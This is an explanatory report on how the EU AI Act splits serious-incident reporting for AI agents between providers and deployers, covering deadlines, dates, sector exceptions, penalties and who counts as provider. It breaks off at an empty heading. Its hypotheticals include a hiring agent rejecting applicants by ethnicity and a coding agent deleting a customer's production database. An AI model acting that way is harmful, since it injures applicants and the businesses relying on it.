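# How the EU AI Act divides incident reporting between providers and deployers of AI agents

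## The two reporting duties and when they start to apply

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It sorts AI systems by risk and applies most of its obligations to those it classes as high-risk. When a high-risk system leads to a serious incident, the company that supplies the system must report the incident to a public authority. The organisation using the system must inform the supplier first and then the authorities.

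The provider's reporting duty is in Article 73 and the deployer's is in Article 26(5). The main official explanation of both is the European Commission's non-binding *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025, the "draft incident guidance"). The Commission describes incident reporting there chiefly as an early warning system, meant to let market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that supervise AI systems, spot harmful patterns and step in.

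### Providers, deployers and agents

Article 3(3), reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* page, defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and then places it on the market or puts it into service under their own name or trademark, whether or not they charge for it. A deployer, under Article 3(4), is a person or body using an AI system under its own authority, unless the use is personal and non-professional. Someone who uses an agent to buy their household groceries is therefore not a deployer and has no reporting duty. A bank that builds a hiring tool under its own name and uses it on its own applicants is both provider and deployer. A user can also become a provider by changing a system or its purpose, which is important for agents that users assemble themselves.

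In this report, an AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing and using tools with little human instruction. The Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's official FAQ answer, *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, takes the view that the Act doesn't need one. An agent typically contains a general-purpose AI model (a model that can perform many kinds of task and go into many systems) and has some kind of interface, which is normally enough to make it an AI system. The Act's rules for AI systems then apply to it. The 2026 amendments mention "Agentic AI" only in a list of codes for the bodies that assess whether products conform to the Act.

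### What counts as a serious incident

Under Article 3(49), a serious incident is an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four harms:

- (a) a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- (b) disruption to the way critical infrastructure is managed or run, if it is both serious and irreversible;
- (c) infringement of obligations under EU law that are there to protect fundamental rights;
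- (d) serious harm to property or the environment.

The Act does not define "incident" on its own. In its draft incident guidance, the European Commission proposes a loose definition, with examples that include misclassifications, sharp drops in accuracy, temporary downtime and unexpected behaviour. Whether any of these is a serious incident depends on the harm that follows. An incident or malfunction counts as the cause if, without it, the harm in its concrete form would not, or probably would not, have happened. Indirect effects count too. For example, a recruitment system that discards well-qualified applicants because of their gender or ethnicity has caused harm even though a human makes the final choice, if the employer looks only at the applications that got through.

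Under the draft, causation should cover only use in line with the system's intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and should exclude incidents that come from users' own wrong or unexpected use. This boundary is fairly clear for a scanner that reads X-rays, but what counts as unexpected use is much less clear for an agent that accepts open-ended instructions.

Under the Commission's thresholds, disruption of critical infrastructure may be irreversible if essential records, such as patient data or financial transactions, cannot be reliably restored. An agent with permission to delete files could therefore cause such disruption without touching any physical equipment. Property damage is serious if the property can no longer serve its purpose, and the loss should in any case exceed 5% of the purchase price.

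Harm (c) is the only one of the four harms for which the Act's text sets no test of gravity. In its draft, the Commission reads it narrowly and says that only infringements that significantly interfere with Charter rights "on a large scale" should be reportable. On that reading, one discriminatory rejection by a hiring agent would probably not count, but a pattern of them would. However, one of the draft's examples of indirect causation is a credit-scoring system that wrongly marks a single person as unreliable, who then doesn't get the loan. That case seems unlikely to pass the large-scale test.

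### High-risk systems only

The definition of a serious incident covers all AI systems, but the two reporting duties apply only to high-risk ones. Under Article 6, a system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by the EU product-safety laws in Annex I, such as those on medical devices and lifts. A system is also high-risk if it is intended for a use listed in Annex III. These uses include hiring and other employment decisions, education, policing, migration control, the courts, biometrics, critical infrastructure and access to essential services. Under Article 6(3), a system on the Annex III list is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, but the provider has to document that assessment.

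An agent that reads CVs, ranks applicants and books interviews with the best of them will normally be high-risk, because recruitment is an Annex III use, as the law firm COBALT notes in its summary of the new rules. If the agent starts filtering out applicants from one ethnic group, the employer, as deployer, must inform the vendor and then the authorities. The vendor, as provider, must report to the market surveillance authority.

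Neither duty applies when a coding agent deletes a customer's production database, even though the damage may be larger than in the previous example and might well meet the definition of serious harm to property. Writing software is not an Annex III use, and the agent is not a safety component of a regulated product. For the same reasons, neither duty applies when a shopping agent spends all the money in a company's account on the wrong goods. Most AI systems are in this position. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the European Commission repeats an estimate from the time of the original proposal that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements at all.

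The provider of the model inside the coding agent may also have a reporting duty, separate from those in Article 73 and Article 26(5). Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the most capable class, to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises such models. The obligations for these models began to apply on 2 August 2025.

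Some providers of high-risk systems have a narrower reporting duty. Under *Article 73*, the European Commission's consolidated text of the provision, providers of medical devices report only infringements of fundamental rights. The same applies to providers of Annex III systems who already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU law. The 2026 amendments moved machinery to the part of Annex I where Article 73 does not apply, and the Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation. An AI safety component in a factory robot will therefore come under different incident rules from an AI hiring tool.

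### The dates, and a mismatch between them

The Act was originally due to apply generally from 2 August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the "Digital Omnibus on AI" (here the 2026 amending regulation), entered into force on 27 July 2026. Its full text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amending regulation postponed Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, which contain the main high-risk rules, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. These sections include the classification rules in Article 6, the rules on who becomes a provider in Article 25, and the deployer's obligations in Article 26.

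Article 73 is in Chapter IX, on post-market monitoring and market surveillance, not in Chapter III. The legislators did not change the date on which Chapter IX starts to apply.

| Rule | Place in the Act | Formal date of application |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions of provider, deployer and serious incident (Article 3) | Chapter I | 2 February 2025 |
| Provider's duty to report (Article 73) | Chapter IX | 2 August 2026 |
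| Classification (Article 6), change of provider (Article 25), deployer's duties (Article 26), for Annex III systems | Chapter III | 2 December 2027 |
| The same rules, for Annex I systems | Chapter III | 2 August 2028 |

On paper, the provider's duty to report starts to apply sixteen months before the deployer's duty to inform the provider, and before the rules that determine which systems are high-risk.

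On a literal reading, Article 73 already applies. The Future of Life Institute gives its start date as 2 August 2026. Two other descriptions of the amendments fit this reading, though neither mentions Article 73 by name. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) lists the general date as unchanged except for provisions with their own dates, and *Digital Omnibus AI*, by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, places the postponed requirements in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Another change arguably supports this reading too. The legislators added a new Article 75(1a), which sends some providers' reports to the AI Office instead of the national authority, so they were already considering incident reporting and could have postponed Article 73 at the same time, but they did not.

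The other reading is that incident reporting starts together with the rest of the high-risk rules. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, takes this view without qualification in its *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, where the reporting obligation applies from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The guidelines don't explain how these dates follow from Article 113, which sets when the Act's rules apply, and they don't follow from the wording of that article alone.

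In practice, however, nobody has to report under Article 73 yet. It binds providers of high-risk AI systems, and Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, does not yet apply. The Commission explained the consequence in December 2025, when it answered national delegations' questions about its proposal for the amendments. According to the slides, the European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), no AI system counts as high-risk until Article 6 applies. Obligations outside the postponed sections may already apply, but they "do not yet have practical effect" because nobody is subject to them.

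The slides have limited authority because they are a working document about a proposal, and they use Article 86 as their example, not Article 73. But the final regulation postponed the same three sections, and the reasoning also applies to any duty on providers of high-risk systems.

Other parts of the amended Act support the same reading. Article 72, on post-market monitoring, is also in Chapter IX and also kept its old date, yet the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on the monitoring plan that the article requires. That deadline would make very little sense if the monitoring duty took practical effect in August 2026 rather than December 2027. And because Article 26 is postponed, applying Article 73 before then would make providers responsible for reporting incidents that deployers had no duty under the Act to disclose.

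The literal reading is therefore right about the form of the law, but Latvijas Banka is right about its effect, since a provider of a hiring agent has no enforceable duty under Article 73 today. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that several Member States have yet to appoint authorities to supervise certain AI systems, so a provider that wanted to report anyway might have no one to report to.

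Neither reading settles how to treat an incident that happens before the date but is discovered after it. For example, a hiring agent might discriminate in November 2027 and its provider might find out in January 2028. Article 73 has no transitional rule for incidents that happened before the system legally became high-risk.

### Systems already on the market

The straddling case will not arise for many agents because of Article 111(2). As amended, it exempts operators of high-risk systems that were on the market or in service before the high-risk rules apply, unless the system's design changes significantly from that date on. The exemption covers the whole Regulation except the prohibited practices in Article 5, so it includes both the provider's duty under Article 73 and the deployer's under Article 26(5). It is also a second reason why Article 73 can hardly bind anyone yet, since every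 Annex III system now on sale was on sale before 2 December 2027, when the high-risk rules start to apply to such systems.

According to recital 39 of the amending regulation, the exemption depends on when the first unit of a given "type and model" reached the EU market, so it also covers later units. If a vendor lawfully sells one copy of a hiring agent in November 2027, it can sell the same agent to new customers in 2029, and neither the vendor nor those customers will have to report incidents under the Act. The main exception is for systems intended for use by public authorities. Providers and deployers of these systems must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design has changed.

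How long an agent stays exempt depends on what counts as a significant change in design. The recital refers to units and models, which suits physical products better than software. A new user interface is presumably not a significant change, but replacing the underlying model with a more capable one or giving the agent new tools plausibly is. If that's right, most exempt agents will lose their exemption fairly quickly, because few commercial agents go long without a better model or new tools. But the Act does not say so, and there is no case law.

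Older summaries may be out of date on this point. The Commission's own *Frequently Asked Questions* still gives 2 August 2026 as the cut-off for older systems and 31 December 2030 as the date for public authorities, but neither date is in the amended Article 111(2).

### The Commission's guidance

Article 73(7) required the Commission to issue guidance on the provider's duty by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft and a reporting template on 26 September 2025 and took comments until 7 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) consultation notice. The draft is unfinished. Its list of situations in which a deployer should count as unable to reach the provider has one entry followed by an ellipsis, and a sentence about when providers should communicate with the bodies that certify products ends at a colon.

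The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026. The draft was apparently not final by then. Latvijas Banka lists it among the texts out for consultation, on a page that already reflects the July 2026 amendments. A final version may have appeared since the summer, so anyone relying on the details should check. Until there is one, the large-scale test for fundamental rights and the 5% threshold for property are proposals, and even a final version would not bind a court.

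In *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, the European Commission promised many more texts for 2026 besides the incident guidance. They include guidelines on the obligations of providers and deployers, on responsibilities along the AI value chain, and on substantial modification, a term close to the "significant changes" of Article 111(2). For agents, these may matter more than the incident guidance, since they should help determine who the provider is. The amended Article 96 gives the Commission an explicit mandate for guidelines on Articles 25 and 26, but sets no deadline. Latvijas Banka's list of drafts includes guidelines on high-risk classification and on incidents, but none yet on the obligations of providers and deployers.

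## How a report moves from deployer to provider to authority

Once the high-risk rules apply, the deployer will often be the first to learn of an incident, because it sees what the agent does from day to day.

### The deployer's three duties

The European Commission's *Article 26*, the official online text of the provision, contains three duties in paragraph 5, and they're easy to run together.

The deployer must monitor the system according to the instructions for use and, where relevant, send the provider information for its post-market monitoring. In a routine case, a staffing firm might tell its vendor that a hiring agent has started to misread foreign diplomas, and neither would have to notify an authority.

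If the deployer has reason to think that the system may present a risk even when used as instructed, it must warn the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and it must stop using the system. These duties apply even if no harm has happened yet.

A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authorities. In its draft incident guidance, the European Commission proposes defining "immediately" as within 24 hours.

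The requirement to suspend use applies when a deployer warns of a risk, not when it reports an incident. This usually makes no difference, because serious harm caused by an agent in normal use is good reason to expect more. The distinction could matter when the harm comes from foreseeable misuse. The draft treats such incidents as reportable, but harm that occurs when a deployer ignores the instructions doesn't necessarily show that following them is risky.

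Deployers that are law enforcement authorities don't have to hand over sensitive operational data. Deployers that are financial institutions meet the monitoring duty by complying with the internal governance rules of financial services law, but the Act has no equivalent provision for the incident notice.

The deployer must notify the authority even when the provider responds at once. The words "first" and "then" in Article 26(5) only set the order of the notices. Some summaries leave this unclear. Taylor Wessing (2025) mentions only the provider as the recipient of the deployer's notice. DLA Piper's *European Commission seeks feedback on draft guidance on serious AI incidents* (2025) includes the authority in the deployer's part of the process only if the deployer cannot reach the provider. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) lists both recipients, as the Act does. A staffing firm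 that told only its vendor would break Article 26(5), however quickly the vendor then reported the incident. The direct notice also ensures that the authority learns of the incident if the provider wrongly concludes that its agent did not cause it.

### What the provider must do

Under Article 73, the provider reports to the market surveillance authority of each Member State where the incident occurred. If the provider doesn't know the exact place, the European Commission proposes using the deployer's business location. This proposal may often apply to agents that deal with people online.

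The provider must report immediately once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and normally no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The 15-day limit matters for a provider that is still investigating, since one that has established the link must already report at once. Taylor Wessing describe the deadlines as starting when the provider is aware of the incident and has also established the link, which can't be quite right because the 15-day limit would then have almost no effect.

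Two kinds of case have shorter limits in the European Commission's consolidated text:

- If a person has died, the limit is 10 days, and the provider must report as soon as it suspects that the system was the cause.
- For a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a "widespread infringement", the limit is two days.

A widespread infringement is, roughly, a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests across several Member States. One version of the definition requires the same operator to commit the breach in at least three Member States at once. Under the draft guidance, the two-day limit applies only if the infringement is also a serious incident.

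Article 73(2) adds that the reporting period must take account of the incident's severity. The more natural reading seems to be that a provider should use less of the 15 days when the incident is more severe, which would also fit the shorter limit for deaths. *AI Act Incident Notification*, a 2024 legal commentary, instead treats severity as a possible justification for a provider that takes longer.

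A provider that doesn't yet have all the facts may file an incomplete report and complete it later. Under the Commission's draft, if nobody knows after two days whether an infrastructure disruption is irreversible, the provider should still send an initial report.

After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before investigating in a way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes. In the draft, the European Commission interprets such alterations broadly, to include updating the software or changing the configuration of the components involved, overwriting training data, disabling monitoring tools and modifying log files.

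The obvious repairs to an agent, such as rewriting its standing instructions or replacing the model, are the changes most likely to destroy the evidence. The vendor doesn't need permission to make these changes, but it has to tell the authorities first. A vendor that updates its agent every few days would probably have to pause its normal releases or announce them to the authorities.

The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) lists recalls, withdrawals from the market and sales bans among the possible measures. If the incident concerns fundamental rights, the authority must also inform the national bodies that protect those rights. National authorities must notify the Commission of every serious incident, whether or not they have acted on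 it.

### Whose awareness starts the clock

Suppose a staffing firm uses a vendor's hiring agent that is too new to qualify for the exemption for older systems. On 1 March 2028 the firm finds that the agent has rejected many applicants because of their ethnicity. The vendor learns of this on 4 March. The vendor's deadline depends on whether it runs from the date the firm became aware or the date the vendor did. The table also gives the deadlines under the shorter limits, using the same two dates.

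| Limit | If the deployer's awareness counts (1 March) | If the provider's awareness counts (4 March) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 days (general rule) | 16 March | 19 March |
| 10 days (death) | 11 March | 14 March |
| 2 days (critical infrastructure, widespread infringement) | 3 March | 6 March |

Under the general rule, the vendor has three fewer days to report, which is manageable. But if the firm uses the agent in four Member States, the discrimination may be a widespread infringement, in which case the limit falls to two days. If those days are counted from when the firm became aware, the deadline passes on 3 March, a day before the vendor learns of the incident.

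The wording of Article 73 allows this result, because all three deadlines run from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. In its draft, the European Commission counts only from the provider's awareness in the main passage on deadlines, but writes "provider/deployer" in an earlier passage on infrastructure. The law firm Freshfields also counts from the provider's awareness.

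The Commission's main reading, which counts from the provider's awareness of the incident, is probably right. The deadlines and Article 73(5), which covers who may file an incomplete report, both use the phrase "where applicable". In Article 73(5), it most naturally refers to a deployer that is reporting in the provider's place. If it means the same in the deadlines, each limit runs from the awareness of whoever has to report, which gives the words a purpose and doesn't create a deadline that nobody could meet. However, this reading lets a provider gain time by being hard to contact, whereas counting from the deployer's awareness would give providers a reason to build fast reporting channels.

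No court has decided the point. The paragraph on deaths is a little harder to fit in, because it mentions a deployer establishing or suspecting the causal link without the words "where applicable". A careful vendor would work to the earlier date whenever it can.

The problem is smaller if deployers report promptly. Under the draft's 24-hour rule, the firm should have told the vendor by 2 March, two days earlier than it did. The two readings would then differ by at most one day. By the same standard, the firm should also have notified the authority by 2 March, well before the vendor's report was due on either reading of the 15-day limit.

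### When the provider does not answer

If the deployer can't reach the provider, Article 73 applies to the deployer "mutatis mutandis", meaning with the necessary changes. The draft guidance treats a provider as unreachable if it doesn't answer within 24 hours, but doesn't specify whether an automatic acknowledgement counts as an answer. This matters in practice for a firm that can contact its vendor only through a support form.

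In the hiring example, suppose the firm writes to the vendor on 1 March and has heard nothing a day later. The firm must then make the full report itself. The time limit clearly runs from when the firm itself became aware, so the general deadline is 16 March. If the two-day limit applies, the firm has until 3 March, one day after it could conclude that the vendor wasn't going to reply.

The firm can easily take over some of the provider's tasks. It can describe the incident, say how many applicants the agent rejected and answer the authority's questions. It can also file an incomplete report, which Article 73(5) expressly allows deployers to do.

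The investigation is harder. The firm can compare the agent's decisions across ethnic groups and preserve its own settings and records, but it can't examine the model or find out whether the vendor's other customers have the same problem. Its risk assessment will therefore cover little beyond its own use of the agent. It also can't stop the vendor from updating a hosted agent and overwriting the evidence.

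Corrective action divides in a similar way. The firm can switch the agent off and have people review the rejected applications, but it can't retrain the model, fix the software or withdraw the product from other customers.

It is unclear how much of this the law expects. The deployer probably must do whatever lies within its control, because Article 26(5) carries over Article 73 as a whole. The authority would then have to get the rest from the vendor. But the paragraphs of Article 73 on deadlines and incomplete reports mention the deployer, while the paragraph on investigation mentions only the provider, so a deployer may have to report but not investigate.

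The law firm Freshfields writes that the provider's obligations pass to the deployer, but doesn't explain what changes. Another firm, DLA Piper, describes a lighter role, in which the deployer cooperates with the authority to manage the incident and limit its wider effects. *AI Act Incident Notification* says the deployer has to act as the "front line". None of the three separates the tasks a deployer can perform from those it can't.

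There is also no rule for a provider that responds late. If the vendor answers on 6 March, its own duty under Article 73(1) presumably applies from then on, since the fallback does not release it from that duty. The authority might then receive a notice and a full report from the firm, and another report from the vendor.

### When the provider reports to the AI Office

A vendor that builds its hiring agent on another company's model normally reports serious incidents to a national authority. If one company, or companies in the same group, developed both the general-purpose AI model and the system, the provider reports them to the AI Office instead. This rule is in Article 75(1a), which was added in 2026 and is included in the European Commission's *Article 75*. The deadlines and the duty to investigate stay the same.

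The AI Office does not supervise every system of this kind. The full amending regulation, published by the Future of Life Institute, leaves the following with national authorities:

- systems related to products under the Annex I safety laws;
- critical infrastructure systems under Annex III;
- certain systems provided by law enforcement authorities, border authorities and financial institutions;
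- systems used in the administration of justice.

The AI Office also supervises AI systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine, whoever made the model.

The AI Office's authority extends to a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the same group. An independent staffing firm therefore still notifies the national authority, even when its vendor reports to the AI Office. If the vendor does not respond and the firm has to report in its place, that report should presumably also go to the national authority, because Article 26(5) refers to Article 73, not Article 75(1a).

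The deployer's notice matters because the provider's report may not go directly to the authority in the country where the harm happened. The AI Office must promptly forward the relevant information to the authority of the Member State where the provider or its legal representative is located. Suppose the vendor is in Ireland and the agent rejects applicants in Poland. The vendor's report goes to the AI Office and then to the Irish authority. Under these rules, only the staffing firm's report goes directly to the Polish authority. If the firm wrongly believes that telling the vendor is enough, the Polish authority may not hear of the incident until another authority passes it on.

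### Sectors with their own reporting rules

Article 73(9) limits the reporting duty to infringements of fundamental rights for Annex III systems whose providers have equivalent duties under other laws. Article 73(10) sets the same limit for medical devices, and those reports go to an authority that each Member State chooses for the purpose.

In its draft guidance, the European Commission applies the exception for Annex III systems to whole sectors. Operators in energy, water and digital infrastructure already report serious disruptions under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive and the NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity. NIS2 requires an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification. Financial firms report major IT incidents under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). A&O Shearman's *The European Commission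 publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025) gives examples of what would remain reportable under the AI Act, including discriminatory loan approvals and a power-supply system that discriminates against low-income areas.

The draft doesn't fit the statute very well here. Article 73(9) depends on whether the provider has an equivalent duty. A grid operator has one under NIS2, but the software company that sold it an agent may not. If the exception covers the whole sector, a company without one would not have to report a disruption under either law, and the two-day deadline for critical infrastructure would apply to very little. Yet elsewhere in the draft, the Commission tells providers to treat some disruptions that operators have reported under NIS2 as serious incidents under the AI Act. *AI Act Incident Notification* had already asked whether "equivalent" refers to the reporting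 procedure or to the seriousness of the incident, and the draft leaves that open.

The deployer's position is also uncertain, since Article 26(5) contains no sector exception. Read literally, it requires a hospital whose diagnostic system injures a patient to notify the market surveillance authority, while the manufacturer reports the injury only under medical device law. Probably no one intended this. Article 73(10) limits "the notification of serious incidents" for such devices in general terms, and an authority could reasonably apply the limit to the hospital too.

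Despite the exceptions, the vendor of the hiring agent would have to report discrimination by ethnicity because it infringes fundamental rights. This would apply even if the vendor were a bank with full duties under DORA.

### Penalties for failing to report

Article 99(4) caps fines at €15 million or 3% of a company's global turnover in the previous year, whichever is higher. The Future of Life Institute's *Chapter XII* lists the provisions these fines apply to, which include the deployer's obligations under Article 26 but not Article 73. A large staffing firm with a turnover of €1 billion could therefore be fined up to €30 million for failing to notify. For small and medium-sized companies, including the "small mid-caps" added in 2026, the cap is the lower of the two amounts.

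The vendor still faces penalties, because Article 99(1), quoted in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, requires Member States to set effective, proportionate and dissuasive penalties for any infringement of the Act. But national law then sets the amount for a breach of Article 73, so it may differ between countries. Latham & Watkins write that failure to report carries fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, but for providers under national supervision, that doesn't follow directly from Article 99(4).

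The higher ceiling on fines can apply indirectly. Article 99(4) covers the provider's obligations under Article 16, which include having a quality management system, and Article 17 requires that system to contain procedures for reporting serious incidents. A provider with no such procedures could face the full fine, while one that had good procedures but failed to follow them in one case would have a better argument that only national penalties apply.

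For providers under the AI Office, the 2026 amendments closed this gap. Article 75c(4)(a) extends the fines in Article 99(4) to breaches of any applicable provision, including those missing from the list. The AI Office can also impose periodic payments of up to 5% of average daily income or worldwide annual turnover per day, for example on a company that ignores a decision ordering it to comply. Two vendors that fail to report the same kind of discrimination could face different maximum fines because one built its own model and the other licensed one.

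## Who counts as the provider of an assembled agent

In the hiring example so far, one vendor made the agent and one staffing firm used it, but many agents have several makers. One company trains the model, another writes the software that lets the model plan and call tools, and the employer adds its own instructions and connects the agent to its applicant records. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a compliance guide for companies that build agents, points out that the rules on becoming a provider may apply at several of these layers at once. Each participant therefore has to check whether it counts as a provider before the agent reaches its users.

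### How a deployer becomes the provider

Article 25(1) makes a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party the provider in three situations. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), here the "draft classification guidelines", list them:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service.
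- It substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk.

A staffing firm that offers a vendor's hiring agent to clients under its own brand becomes the provider, even if it doesn't change the software. The branding rule lets contracts allocate the obligations differently, so the firm and the vendor could agree that the vendor will keep reporting incidents. Whether an authority would have to accept such an agreement is untested.

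Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the high-risk requirements. The change must also affect compliance with those requirements or alter the purpose the provider assessed. Nannini and colleagues interpret this to mean that an agent that picks tools from a documented and assessed catalogue has not been substantially modified, while one that updates its model's weights from deployment data may have been. An employer that only adjusts the settings its vendor offers probably does not become the provider, but one that connects the agent to a social media search tool the vendor never assessed might.

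The hardest case is an agent whose behaviour drifts as it accumulates memory. Nobody has modified the agent in the ordinary sense, so the vendor presumably remains the provider.

When Article 25(1) applies, the original provider stops being the provider "of that specific AI system". The vendor in the social media example would still have to report incidents involving its other customers' agents.

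### Four versions of the hiring agent

The table shows who has to act if the agent discriminates against applicants once the high-risk rules apply.

| Who assembled the agent | Provider | Who reports |
|---|---|---|
| A vendor, on another company's model | The vendor | The employer notifies the vendor and the authority; the vendor files the Article 73 report |
| An employer, by turning a general-purpose agent to hiring against its maker's clear terms | Probably the employer | The employer, in both roles |
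| An employer, using a general-purpose agent whose maker never consistently excluded hiring | The maker, under the draft classification guidelines | The employer notifies the maker and the authority; the maker files the Article 73 report |
| A firm, for its own use only | The firm | The firm notifies the authority as deployer; whether it also owes an Article 73 report is unclear |

A vendor that builds a system on another company's model is the system's provider, because it sells the system under its own name. If the vendor retrains the model heavily, it can also become a model provider. Nannini and colleagues cite a non-binding Commission threshold of one third of the original training compute. The vendor would then have obligations for the model in addition to its duty under Article 73.

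Suppose the maker of a general-purpose office agent has clearly excluded recruitment, but an employer uses it to rank job applicants anyway. By changing the agent's purpose, the employer becomes its provider as well as its deployer. With no separate provider to inform, the employer must file the full report, investigate and correct the fault itself, even though it probably can't examine the model. Article 26(5) does not require it to tell the original maker, so other employers using the agent the same way may get no warning.

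What counts as changing a system's purpose isn't settled. Setting up a permanent workflow for screening CVs probably changes it. A manager who pastes in five CVs once and asks for a ranking has ignored the maker's terms, but arguably hasn't changed the system's purpose. The European Commission's promised guidelines on Article 25 should explain when each of the three situations arises.

**The maker never consistently excluded hiring.** A system's intended purpose depends on what its provider writes in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. Under paragraph 12 of the draft classification guidelines, if those materials present the system as broadly applicable and don't consistently exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes those uses, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. A ban in the terms of service doesn't exclude a use that the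 maker's examples or marketing promote.

An office agent would therefore be high-risk from the start if its demonstration video showed it sorting CVs, even if its terms forbade using it for recruitment. An employer who used it to sort CVs would not have changed its purpose, so the maker would have to report incidents.

This reading would turn many makers of general-purpose agents into providers of high-risk systems. A maker could object that paragraph 10 of the same draft separates intended purpose from reasonably foreseeable misuse, yet paragraph 12 uses foreseeability to help decide what the maker intended. Paragraph 12 addresses only how the maker describes the system. Nannini and colleagues, writing before the draft appeared, go further and advise makers to block high-risk uses technically as well as by contract, because a general disclaimer may not survive scrutiny if the agent's tools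 make such uses trivially easy.

The employer and the maker may each believe that the other is the provider. If the maker replies that it isn't the provider, the employer has still reached the maker, so the fallback for providers who can't be reached doesn't clearly apply. The employer still has to notify the authority under Article 26(5), and a cautious employer would also file a full report.

**A firm builds an agent only for itself.** Article 73(1) covers providers of high-risk systems "placed on the Union market". A firm that builds a hiring agent and uses it only on its own applicants has put the agent into service but has not supplied it to anyone. Read literally, Article 73(1) does not cover that firm. Article 25(2) supports the literal reading because it refers to a provider that placed a system on the market "or put it into service", so the legislators evidently could have included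 both in Article 73(1).

The purpose of the rule supports a broader reading, since an authority needs early warning of a discriminatory agent whoever built it. The literal reading also has the odd result that an employer repurposing a purchased agent would have to report, because somebody placed that agent on the market, while an employer that built its own would not.

The literal reading seems to fit the text better, but it leaves a smaller gap in reporting than it appears to. Article 26(5) applies whether or not the system was placed on the market, so the firm must still notify the authority as a deployer. The firm might not, however, have to file the full report, meet its deadlines or investigate the incident.

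### Agents made of several parts

An employer might also buy a CV reader, a ranking module and an interview scheduler from three vendors and link them. *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Nugteren's policy brief for the Mila AI institute in Quebec, says that under the draft classification guidelines, such parts count as a single AI system if together they influence a high-risk decision, and no part escapes classification. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that the principle extends to agentic systems that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose.

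This gives a clearer answer than Nannini and colleagues could. In their analysis, an agent that delegates to three specialist agents might be one system or four, depending on whether the specialists' makers sell them separately. The principle determines whether the combination is high-risk, but not who its provider is. An employer that links the modules itself has most likely developed a system for its own use, so it faces the uncertainty about Article 73(1) that applies to such systems.

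Nugteren observes that the principle doesn't cover risks that arise between agents under separate control when no single configuration serves a high-risk purpose.

The guidelines are still a draft, which the Commission published on 19 May 2026. According to the compliance company Secure Privacy, the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and plans to adopt a final version by the end of the year. No final version appears to have been published by early December. Like the incident guidance, the final guidelines will not be binding.

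### What suppliers owe the provider

An employer that becomes the provider needs help from the company that made the agent. Under Article 25(2), as amended in 2026 and published by the Future of Life Institute, the original provider must cooperate closely with the new one and give it the necessary information, technical access and other assistance. Where relevant, this includes:

- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance;
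- information about known limitations and failure modes;
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

The list mainly concerns conformity assessment, but the duty covers whatever the new provider needs to meet its obligations under the Act. That should include what it needs to investigate an incident.

The original provider is exempt from the duty to cooperate if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. The employer that ignored the office agent's ban on recruitment would therefore have to investigate without the maker's help. Such a ban also keeps the maker from being the provider under paragraph 12 of the draft classification guidelines, so makers have two reasons to write one.

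Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies an AI system, AI model, tools, services, components or processes used or integrated in that system. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply fully with the Act. The 2026 amendments added AI models to the list, so the requirement clearly covers a company whose model runs inside a vendor's agent. The Act sets no response times for these agreements. A vendor may have only two days to report a widespread infringement, so an agreement that gives the model supplier two weeks to answer would be of little help.

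It is unclear how Article 25(4) fits with the exception in Article 25(2). The maker of the office agent has supplied an AI system that the employer now uses as a high-risk one, so Article 25(4) could require the maker to give the assistance that Article 25(2) excuses it from giving. The better view seems to be that the specific exception prevails, because it would otherwise achieve very little.

Third parties that offer tools, services, processes or components to the public under a free and open-source licence don't need to sign an agreement under Article 25(4). A vendor that builds on an open-source agent framework therefore has no right under that article to help from the framework's developers. The exemption doesn't cover general-purpose AI models, even those with an open licence. It is unclear how this works when a vendor downloads a model, because the licence may be its only agreement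 with the model's maker, and open licences rarely promise assistance.

### Tools the agent chooses while running

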